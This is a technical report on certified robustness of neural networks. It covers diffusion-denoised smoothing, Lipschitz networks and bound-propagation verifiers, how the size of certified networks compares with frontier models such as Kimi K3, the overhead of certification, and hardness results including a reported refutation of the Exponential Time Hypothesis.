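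*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided this by placing a denoising network in front of a classifier that someone else had trained. The denoiser removes most of the noise, and the classifier labels the result. Together they form one function from images to classes, so the theorem applies to the pair without changes. But the denoisers of the time were poor, and the method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for the 2019 ResNet-50.

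Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Its training inputs have the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where x is the original image and a is smaller for noisier inputs. Smoothing produces x + σ·noise. Multiplying this by √a gives the form used in training if a = 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.8 for σ = 0.5. The method needs no further training and takes under 15 lines of code.

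For ImageNet, "(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT-large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters that classifies 88.6% of unaltered images correctly. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 14 percentage points higher than the best earlier result. Some of the improvement may come from data, because BEiT was trained on more images than the classifiers it was compared with.

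A diffusion model normally generates an image in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues ran it only once per noisy copy, which was much faster and gave better results. The full process adds fresh noise at every step and fills in details that were not in the original, which can change the image's class. A single step gives a blurry image that is closer to the original. On CIFAR-10, a newer multi-step procedure without added noise did better than the single step. At σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

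Diffusion models are also better at this task than denoisers trained for it. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the classifier labeled 60.1% of images correctly at a noise level of σ = 0.5 when the model was trained only on that level, and 72.3% when it had the standard training on a very wide range of levels.

At high noise levels, even a single step adds content that was not in the input. At a radius of 3.0, the pair reaches 13.1%, well below the 23.4% of the best earlier method, which trained its classifiers specifically for smoothing.

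### ImageNet results since 2022

Later papers have mostly kept the same denoiser and focused on the classifier. Sun and colleagues use the same pair of networks and add a ResNet-50 to choose the noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also combines this diffusion model with BEiT-large, and tests the combination on 250 images.

The highest recent figures come from a smaller system. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) combined the 552-million-parameter denoiser with an 87-million-parameter classifier. The denoiser's mistakes produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on, so the paper fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images, using an attack to find noise that made each one particularly misleading. This raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 74%, compared with 62% without fine-tuning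 and 68% with fine-tuning on random noise.

Lei and colleagues dropped the denoiser and trained a single vision transformer to represent noisy and clean versions of an image similarly. One of their models certifies an image with 10,000 noisy copies in 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for a denoiser and classifier on the same type of processor. They report higher certified accuracy than denoised smoothing at every radius, but they compared against their own rerun of that method with a smaller classifier. The rerun reached 61.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, about ten points below Carlini and colleagues' original system. Lei and colleagues' certified accuracy rose with network size across the three sizes they tried, so larger networks would probably do better.

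The table shows percentage accuracy at several ℓ2 radii. Each row uses the best noise level for each radius, except the row for Sun and colleagues' system, which selects its own noise level.

| System | Parameters of the base model | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 26 million | 500 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 552 + 305 million | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
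| Lei and colleagues | one vision transformer | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 552 + 87 million | 100 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |
| Sun and colleagues | 552 + 305 million, plus a ResNet-50 | – | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | – |

One hundred test images are too few to settle the ranking. With 74 of them certified, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%, which includes Carlini and colleagues' 71.1%. With 1,000 images, the margin is about three points either way. The lead at a radius of 1.0 is larger (64% against 54.3%), but it also needs to be tested on more images.

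Tests use few images because each certificate takes a long time to compute. At 3 minutes 52 seconds per image, one processor would take about 134 days to certify ImageNet's usual test set of 50,000 images.

The table shows no clear benefit from size. The system with the highest figures has 218 million fewer parameters than the 2022 pair, and its advantage comes from better training. No study in the table varies the classifier's size while keeping the rest of a denoised system fixed, so the effect of a much larger base model is unknown.

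Randomized smoothing can also be applied to other kinds of model. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a text-to-image generator as the denoiser for CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) smooths the image input of models that answer in text, and uses another model to sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. It leaves changes to the text input for later work.

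### What the guarantee covers

As with any wrapper, the certificate applies to the whole system, not to the base model alone. When deployed, that system has to add noise and count votes for every input, and it will abstain on some.

Smoothing multiplies the memory needed by the number of copies only if all copies run at once. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) raise this increase as an objection to smoothing in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, but Carlini and colleagues limited it by running their copies in batches of 32. Batching does not reduce the total computation.

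The error probability α applies to each certificate separately. At α = 0.001, up to 50 certificates in a run of 50,000 images could be false on average. With 100,000 copies, lowering α from 0.001 to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The chance of a false certificate is therefore a much smaller obstacle than the number of copies.

Some newer methods reduce the number of copies by replacing sampling with a calculation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network and reports nearly ten times faster certification. On CIFAR-10, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the input values. Such a large jump needs careful checking,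 because a radius computed from an approximate network holds for the real one only if the calculation also bounds the approximation error. Ordinary smoothing avoids this error by sampling the real network.

### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ distance

All the main results above use ℓ2 distance. An ℓ∞ change of ε can alter all d input values by ε at once, which is an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

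For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0013, a third of one brightness step of 1/255. Covering 8/255, a common ℓ∞ radius for small images, would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, σ, the standard deviation of each pixel's noise, would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

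On small images the loss is less severe. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. Carlini and colleagues' best system certifies 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at this ℓ2 radius, almost the same as the 66.04% that α,β-CROWN certified at 2/255 for the interval-trained CNN-7. The smoothed system also has higher ordinary accuracy, 91.2% against 83.54%, though it again had the advantage of extra training data. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best smoothing result in Sun and colleagues' comparison at a radius of 1.75 is 8.8%, far below the 35.49% that the interval-trained network reaches at 8/255.

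Larger images remain recognisable under more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out, and this partly offsets the problem. Shrinking a photograph from 224 to 56 pixels per side averages 16 pixels into one, which divides the noise by four. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times as much noise, which allows an ℓ2 radius four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. In practice, Carlini and colleagues used the same three noise levels for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which makes the ℓ∞ radii on ImageNet about seven times smaller.

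The normal distribution suits ℓ2 distance particularly well, but a different type of noise helps with ℓ1 distance. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used uniform noise and certified 25% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 4.0, compared with 14% for the previous method. Another training technique raised this to 39%.

They proved that no choice of noise removes the barrier for ℓ∞ distance. When the input dimension d is large, smoothing cannot achieve useful certified accuracy at ℓp radii above the order of d^(1/p − 1/2), for any p greater than 2. For ℓ∞, 1/p is zero, so the limit is of order 1/√d, the same rate as for normally distributed noise. The theorem also covers methods that change the noise from one input to another. It does not specify the constant, so it does not give an exact limit for photographs of a given size.

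Yang and colleagues describe two other results from 2020 that support the same conclusion. Blum and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, any noise that protects against ℓp perturbations when p is above 2 must be large in each input value. Kumar and colleagues showed that, for certain families of noise, the ℓ∞ radius must shrink as the number of inputs grows.

The reason is that small changes to many pixels add up. If every pixel becomes brighter by ε, the change is hard to detect in one noisy pixel, but averaging over d pixels makes it √d times easier. The noise in each pixel therefore has to grow by a factor of √d to hide the change from every possible base classifier, and that much noise may also hide the difference between a cat and a dog.

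Yang and colleagues' proof assumes that the certificate depends only on how often the base classifier gives each label. A method that also used the network's weights or layers could avoid the barrier, but it would have to analyse the internals of a large network, which smoothing was designed to avoid.

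## How wide is the gap to frontier models?

The largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as LipNeXt and about 20,000 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the verification contest. It uses only 104 billion parameters at a time, which is about 50 times LipNeXt's total and 750 times VGG-16's. Parameter ratios don't account for how little change per pixel some of the largest certificates cover.

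### Frontier model sizes in late 2026

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many of the largest language models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The size of such a model can be given as its total parameters or as its active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a single token.

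| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |

The figures in the first two rows come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI's technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3* (2026). The figures for the French company Mistral's model come from Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

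*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes K3 as the largest open-weight release as of late July 2026 and mentions a 2.4-trillion-parameter model previewed three days after K3 was announced. The download page for K3's successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, so the ratios in this section use K3. Moonshot acknowledged at K3's launch that the model trailed two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Kimi, 2026). Those models are not necessarily larger, because training data and methods also affect performance. If a closed model had ten trillion parameters, it would be 5,000 times the size of LipNeXt, compared with 1,400 times for K3.

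### The largest network for each method

For each method, the table lists the largest network with published results on test inputs. This excludes the widest interval-trained networks, which have certified accuracy only on training images, and the one-layer network with a billion weights, for which nobody reported a proof. The last two columns show K3's total and active parameters divided by the size of the certified network.

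| Method | Network | Parameters | Input values | Distance and radius | Certified accuracy | Guarantee | Year | K3 total ratio | K3 active ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | Wide CNN-7 | about 35 million | 3,072 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 60.28% | deterministic | 2026 | 80,000 | 3,000 |
| Linear bound propagation | VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | ℓ∞, varies by query | none (18 of 18 queries proved) | deterministic | 2026 | 20,000 | 750 |
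| Lipschitz architecture | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 150,528 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 41.2% | deterministic | 2026 | 1,400 | 52 |
| Lipschitz architecture | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 150,528 | ℓ2, 1 | 22.4% | deterministic | 2026 | 1,400 | 52 |
| Randomized smoothing | Diffusion model and BEiT-large | 857 million | 150,528 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 71.1% | probabilistic | 2022 | 3,300 | 120 |

The input sizes for LipNeXt and the smoothed system assume photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers. The main text of the LipNeXt paper does not state a resolution.

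The ratios change if a network must also reach a minimum accuracy, such as a deterministic certificate for at least half the test images. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt fails this requirement at both radii. The largest network that meets it is a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, for which Hu and colleagues report 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. K3 is about 5,500 times as large as this network, and the certified images are smaller, at 32 by 32 pixels.

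### Total or active parameters?

K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts in a layer, or about 1.8%. The active share of the whole model is higher, at 3.7%, because the attention layers and some other parts run for every token.

Active parameters are a good measure of the computation for one token, but they understate what a certificate would have to cover, because different tokens use different experts. If the 16 experts for each token were selected at random, each expert in a layer would have a 55 in 56 chance of going unused on any given token. After 250 tokens, about a page of text or less, only about 1% of the experts in a layer would still be unused. Routing isn't random in practice, so some texts will use fewer experts, but Moonshot trains K3 to spread the work across them. A proof about K3's answer to even a short document would therefore involve most of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

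The router also makes certification harder. It may send two inputs in the certified set to different experts, so the proof has to cover every expert that the router could pick for any input in the set.

A small version of this problem has already come up in the verification contest. One of its benchmarks comes from a database system in which a first network decides which of several second networks to run. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the designers' explanation that this switch was inconvenient for verifiers or unsupported. The designers replaced all the networks with one larger network. That was feasible for a database index, but doing the same to a mixture of experts would defeat its purpose, which is to avoid running all the weights for every token.

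The total is therefore the better yardstick for certifying whole answers. The active count is more informative about the cost of running the model.

### How much change per pixel does a radius allow?

LipNeXt's ImageNet certificates at 36/255 cover an average change of less than a tenth of a grey level per input value. A grey level is one step on the scale from 0 to 255. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of size R evenly over d input values, each one changes by

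255 × R / √d grey levels.

This is also the root-mean-square change when the attacker spreads the perturbation unevenly. Image files normally store whole grey levels, so it is also useful to know how many values can change by one full level. For an ℓ2 radius of R, that is (255 × R)², up to the number of values in the image.

| Images | Input values | Radius | Average change, in grey levels | Values that can change by one level |
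|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.65 | 1,296 (42%) |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.32 | 1,296 (11%) |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.09 | 1,296 (0.9%) |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.33 | 16,256 (11%) |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | ℓ2, 1 | 0.66 | 65,025 (43%) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 1 | all |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2 | all, by up to two levels |

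Researchers have kept the radius of 36/255 while moving from small images to photographs. A photograph has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same radius allows only a seventh of the average change per input value. LipNeXt's certified accuracies of 41.2% on ImageNet and 73.2% on CIFAR-10 therefore represent quite different amounts of protection, although papers and leaderboards usually print them under the same column heading. A radius of 1 on a photograph is the closest match to 36/255 on CIFAR-10, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that radius is 22.4%.

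A change of 0.09 grey levels is smaller than the typical rounding error in a saved image. When a program shrinks a photograph and saves it with whole grey levels, rounding moves each value by up to half a level, with a root-mean-square change of about 0.29. Over 150,528 values, this adds up to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.44, three times the certified radius of 36/255, so the certificate does not cover the difference between the shrunken image and its saved copy. A radius of 0.5 covers this difference by a small margin.

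The exact resolution matters less than the choice of radius. If the photographs were 256 by 256 pixels, the average changes would be an eighth smaller. If LipNeXt's photographs were only 64 by 64, the average change at a radius of 36/255 would be 0.32 grey levels, the same as in the TinyImageNet row.

By this measure, some of the smallest networks have the strongest certificates. The interval-trained CNN-7 for 64-by-64 ImageNet has about a hundredth of LipNeXt's parameters and certifies only 14.12% of images, but its certificates allow every value to change by one grey level at once. Neither kind of certificate includes the other, though, since an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a single value to change by 36 levels and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 does not.

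### From a fixed image to a long context

Frontier models also take much larger inputs than certified classifiers. K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and if that list had 7,000 entries, a full context would have 7 billion input values. The largest images with certificates in the earlier sections, street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, have 3.1 million values. The contest's largest input, for the Collins Aerospace network, has 1.2 million values, and the contest yielded only counterexamples for that network.

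The comparison of sizes is rough because text has no direct equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. A token either stays the same or becomes a different token, so the obvious substitute for a radius is the number of tokens an attacker may replace. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a million-token context has about 100 billion variants that differ in one token and about 5 × 10²¹ that differ in two. These numbers are far smaller than the number of ways to change a tiny image by shifting its pixels at most one brightness level, but running a frontier model on 100 billion long documents is still infeasible.

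Replacing even a few words in a text can change the right answer. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after its pixels shift by one grey level, so it makes sense to prove that the classification stays the same. But if one word in an email is changed from "approve" to "reject", a good assistant should respond differently. Attackers can also insert or delete text, which changes the position of everything after it.

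Researchers got around the problem for short texts in one contest benchmark. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters sorts the results into two classes. The designers collect several rewordings of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains all their lists. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network gives the same class everywhere in the box. A successful proof certifies the small network but not the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

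K3 also accepts images. For a question about a picture, a researcher could keep the text fixed and define the set of allowed images with the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances used for classifiers. With small changes defined this way, the remaining obstacle would be certifying the network itself.

### Is the gap closing?

The gap depends on the certification method and on how one counts the frontier model's parameters. A suitable comparison for 2022 is Google's PaLM, a language model that used all of its 540 billion parameters for every token.

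| | 2022 | Latest | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, total | 540 billion (PaLM) | 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.2 times |
| Frontier model, active | 540 billion (PaLM) | 104 billion (Kimi K3) | 0.2 times |
| Largest network in the verification contest | 138 million (VGG-16) | 138 million (VGG-16) | none |
| Largest Lipschitz network | 236 million (CPL XL) | 2 billion (LipNeXt) | 8.5 times |
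| Largest smoothed ImageNet system | 857 million | 883 million (2025) | 1.03 times |

The ratio of frontier model size to VGG-16 rose from about 3,900 to 20,000 by total parameters, but fell to 750 by active parameters. It fell because frontier developers adopted mixtures of experts, not because verification improved, since VGG-16 is the comparison network in both years. The growth in total parameters also depends on the starting point, because Google had already built a research model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, most of them idle for any one token.

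#### General-purpose verifiers

The largest jump in the size of networks that verifiers can handle came before 2022. In 2017, Reluplex was tested on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which each have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, the winning verifier settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each.

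In 2022 the contest added VGG-16, a design first published in 2014 that has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Since then the contest has become harder in ways that do not involve size. One benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites networks from earlier rounds so that they compute the same function but have more undecided neurons. Its designers argue that many existing queries fail to distinguish good verifiers because they are too easy or too hard. None of ReluSplitter's networks has more than 625,000 parameters.

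Frontier models have begun to speed up the writing of verifiers, but they have not yet increased the size of the networks that verifiers can handle. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build vibecheck in two months, and the tool placed second in the contest.

#### Lipschitz networks

Lipschitz networks have grown faster than frontier models over the whole period, but most of that growth came early. Hu and colleagues list a Cayley network with 21 million parameters from 2021, CPL XL with 236 million from 2022 and an SLL network with 1.1 billion from 2023. PaLM was about 490 times as large as the SLL network. LipNeXt is less than twice as large as the SLL network, while K3 is five times as large as PaLM, so the gap in total parameters has widened since 2023.

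The SLL network handled only TinyImageNet. On ImageNet, the largest Lipschitz network grew from 51 million parameters in 2023 to 2 billion in 2026, and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 35.0% to 41.2%. Moonshot's flagship model grew by a factor of 2.8 in one year, from K2 to K3. These two series are too short to forecast when, or whether, certifiably robust networks will match frontier models in size.

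LipNeXt is also unusually large for a Lipschitz system. Hu and colleagues write that most such systems still use small convolutional designs with at most 32 million parameters. K3 has almost 90,000 times that many.

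## Does the cost of certification grow faster than the model?

The compute needed for certification does not grow faster than the model for Lipschitz networks, interval bounds and randomized smoothing. One certificate takes a fixed multiple of the compute for one ordinary prediction, whatever the model's size. For linear bound propagation the multiple grows with the number of neurons, and for branch and bound it can grow exponentially. But compute is not the main reason most certified networks are small. When certificates take little compute, the usual problem is that the network loses accuracy or the bounds are too loose to prove anything.

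### The overhead ratio of each method

The overhead ratio is the compute needed to certify one input divided by the compute needed for one ordinary prediction by the same model. A fully connected network with L layers of n neurons each has N = Ln neurons and about Ln² weights, and a prediction uses each weight once.

For a Lipschitz network, the ratio of certification computation to prediction computation is 1, because the prediction's margin gives the radius directly. Someone has to compute or check the Lipschitz constant, but only once per network. An interval pass has a ratio of about 2. For randomized smoothing, the ratio is the number of noisy copies, which is 10,100 if the program uses 100 copies to select the class and 10,000 to estimate its share. That number depends on the radius and the error probability, not on the model. The copies are independent, so more processors can shorten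 the wait.

CROWN's overhead ratio depends on how many quantities it bounds. A backward pass for one quantity takes about as much compute as a prediction, so if intervals supply the ranges of the hidden neurons, bounding K margins takes about as much compute as K predictions. Full CROWN also runs two backward passes for each hidden neuron, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit. These passes cross half the layers on average, so the two together take about as much compute as one prediction, and the overhead ratio is about N, the number of hidden neurons.

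Doubling the width of such a network quadruples its weights and doubles its neurons, so full CROWN takes eight times as much compute. Doubling the depth doubles both, so full CROWN takes four times as much. The compute therefore grows like P^1.5 when the network gets wider and like P² when it gets deeper, where P is the number of parameters.

Real verifiers need less computation than this estimate, because they skip neurons that are always on or always off and because convolutions connect each neuron to only a few others. The contest winner's proofs for VGG-16, which has 13.6 million neurons, took 9 to 1,103 seconds. If an ordinary prediction takes about 5 milliseconds on the contest's hardware, each proof took as long as about 2,000 to 220,000 predictions.

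Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, put the worst case for case-splitting methods, such as branch and bound, at 2ⁿ sub-problems for n ReLU neurons, but they found that a verifier can ignore many of the neurons in practice.

| Method | Overhead ratio | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz architecture | 1 | none |
| Interval bounds | about 2 | none |
| Randomized smoothing | number of copies, often 10,000 to 100,000 | none |
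| Linear bounds, with intervals for hidden neurons | about the number of margins | none |
| Full CROWN | up to about the number of neurons | grows with the neurons |
| Branch and bound | up to 2^u times the cost of one bound, for u undecided neurons | exponential in the worst case |

### Overhead in training

Training with interval bounds roughly doubles the compute for each step, and newer methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP add the compute needed to run an attack. Smoothing requires no training if a ready-made denoiser is available.

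LipNeXt's extra computation comes from the update that keeps each matrix orthogonal. Hu and colleagues limit this update to five matrix multiplications, or 5n³ steps for a matrix of width n. Ordinary training takes about 3Tn² steps for the same matrix, where T is the number of image positions in a batch, so the update increases computation by a fraction of 5n/(3T). For the two-billion-parameter network (n = 5,792) and a batch of 1,000 images with 200 positions each, that is about 5%. At a width of 100,000 and the same batch, it would be 83%. This overhead grows with the model, but only in proportion to its width, and larger batches reduce it.

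### An example with a trillion parameters

Suppose a fully connected ReLU classifier has 100 hidden layers of 100,000 neurons and 1,000 classes. It has a trillion weights and ten million neurons. Frontier models use attention and experts instead, so this calculation only concerns size. One prediction takes 2 trillion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Suppose also that the hardware performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100 processor at 16-bit precision, although the weights would fill the memory of at least 25 processors with 80 GB each.

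| Calculation | Equivalent predictions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 1 | 0.002 seconds |
| Lipschitz certificate | 1 | 0.002 seconds |
| Interval bounds | 2 | 0.004 seconds |
| Linear bounds, with intervals for hidden neurons | about 1,000 | 2 seconds |
| Smoothing with 10,000 copies | 10,100 | 20 seconds |
| Full CROWN | about 10 million | 5.6 hours |
| Branch and bound, a million cases with one pass each | 1 million more | 33 minutes more |

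Most of these times are practical. A language model makes one prediction per token, so writing 10,000 tokens takes as many predictions as smoothing one input. Even full CROWN would be feasible for an important query, and skipping the neurons that are always on or off could make it much faster.

The example gives no reason to expect that the calculations would prove anything. With random weights, each extra layer of this width would make interval bounds about 250 times looser relative to the true range, so after 100 layers they would be about 10²⁴⁰ times looser. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants would be about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. Training can reduce both numbers, but only by restricting what the network computes.

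Branch and bound cannot make up for such loose bounds. If 1% of a network's 10 million neurons are undecided, that leaves 100,000 neurons to split on, and a million cases cover every on/off combination of only about 20.

### Is compute or accuracy the limit?

If compute were what held certification back, more of it should raise certified accuracy.

With randomized smoothing, the compute needed for certification hardly grows faster than the model. In an experiment by Lei and colleagues, using ten times as many noisy copies of each input added at most one percentage point of certified accuracy, although more copies are essential at radii near the sampling limit. The larger losses come from the noise, which makes inputs harder for the base classifier to classify. Compute still limits who can use the method, since few services could run a model 10,000 times per query.

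Once a Lipschitz network is trained, certifying its predictions takes essentially no extra computation, but the largest LipNeXt certifies only 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255. The last doubling in size added 0.9 percentage points at this radius and 1.3 at a radius of 1. If every further doubling added as much, a trillion-parameter version would certify about 49% of images at the smaller radius and 34% at the larger. One doubling is a weak basis for projecting nine more, but the projection suggests that size alone would not close the accuracy gap.

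With interval training, what limits certification depends on the radius. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the limit is accuracy, since the verifier rarely runs out of time and certified accuracy has stayed near 35% through years of new methods. At 2/255, timeouts on the Wide CNN-7 show that compute matters too, though that compute goes into branch and bound rather than the interval bounds.

Compute and memory matter most directly for linear bound propagation, because a verifier can use more of either to get tighter bounds. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) presented a forerunner of CROWN that was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex on small networks, but the radii it certified were a half to a third of the exact ones.

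### Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by showing that networks can encode 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact encoding with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause gets four neurons:

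1. Three neurons, one per term of the clause, compute ReLU(t − 1/2), where t is the variable's value, or 1 minus that value if the term has a "not". With an output weight of 2/3, each true term adds 1/3 to the output.
2. The fourth neuron computes ReLU(s − 1/3), where s is the average of the three values of t. It has an output weight of −1, so it subtracts 1/3 for every true term after the first.

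A satisfied clause thus adds exactly 1/3 to the output, and an unsatisfied one adds nothing. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the best choice of zeros and ones. With m clauses, the output can reach m/3 only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. To prove that the output stays below m/3, a complete verifier therefore has to solve the 3-SAT problem.

Soltanalian shows that verification stays hard for some networks even after random noise has changed every weight, so the hard cases do not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0005, for weights between −1 and 1. The result assumes that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. It covers networks that an adversary designed before the noise was added, so typical trained networks could still be easier to verify.

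Even approximating the answer is hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the ℓ1 distance to the nearest adversarial example to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For CNN-7's 230,000 neurons, ln n is about 12, although the theorem concerns growth with n rather than any one network size.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) examines networks with few inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each one, so a simple verifier can check every piece. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and five inputs can have up to about 8 trillion pieces. A sixth input raises the maximum to about 1,400 trillion. Froese and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, the running time of any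 verification algorithm must have an exponent that rises with the number of inputs. They also proved that approximating the Lipschitz constant of a network with three or more layers is NP-hard. Lipschitz architectures avoid this problem by fixing a bound on the constant in advance.

### What the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-completeness does not by itself prove that a problem takes exponential time. For stronger statements, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

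The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post. Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent eventually grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which is what ETH ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model found. Both algorithms can even count the satisfying assignments, and both results have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

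Two claims about verification relied on ETH and now need another proof. Weng and colleagues used ETH to rule out algorithms that approximate the distance to an adversarial example in fewer than about 2^(n^c) steps, for some constant c between 0 and 1. Froese and colleagues used it to conclude that checking every linear piece is essentially the best possible strategy. Fortnow points out that the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false, so both claims may still be true.

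| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification is NP-complete (Katz and colleagues) | none | stands |
| Approximating the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (Froese and colleagues) | none | stands |
| No fast approximation of the ℓ1 distance within about ln n (Weng and colleagues) | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Random noise does not make verification easy (Soltanalian) | NP is not contained in BPP | stands |
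| No 2^(o(n^c)) algorithm for the same ℓ1 approximation (Weng and colleagues) | ETH | unsupported |
| Checking every linear piece is essentially optimal (Froese and colleagues) | ETH | unsupported |

Verification remains NP-complete because the proof doesn't depend on how long 3-SAT takes to solve. It requires only a polynomial-time translation of 3-SAT into verification and a polynomial-time way to check a proposed counterexample. The new algorithm is also far from polynomial, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

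A faster 3-SAT algorithm doesn't necessarily give a faster verifier, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can greatly increase the number of variables. Computational Complexity gives this as the reason the algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem. Translating neural network verification into 3-SAT probably has the same difficulty. Encoding CNN-7's arithmetic in logic would take hundreds of variables for each of at least 17 million multiplications, or billions in total, while branch and bound has at most 230,000 neurons to split on.

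The improvement also appears only at extremely large sizes. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, the factor log log n / √log n equals 1 at n = 65,536 and falls to one-half only at n = 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The actual algorithm needs even larger inputs before it improves on exhaustive search. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from its parameters that it is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

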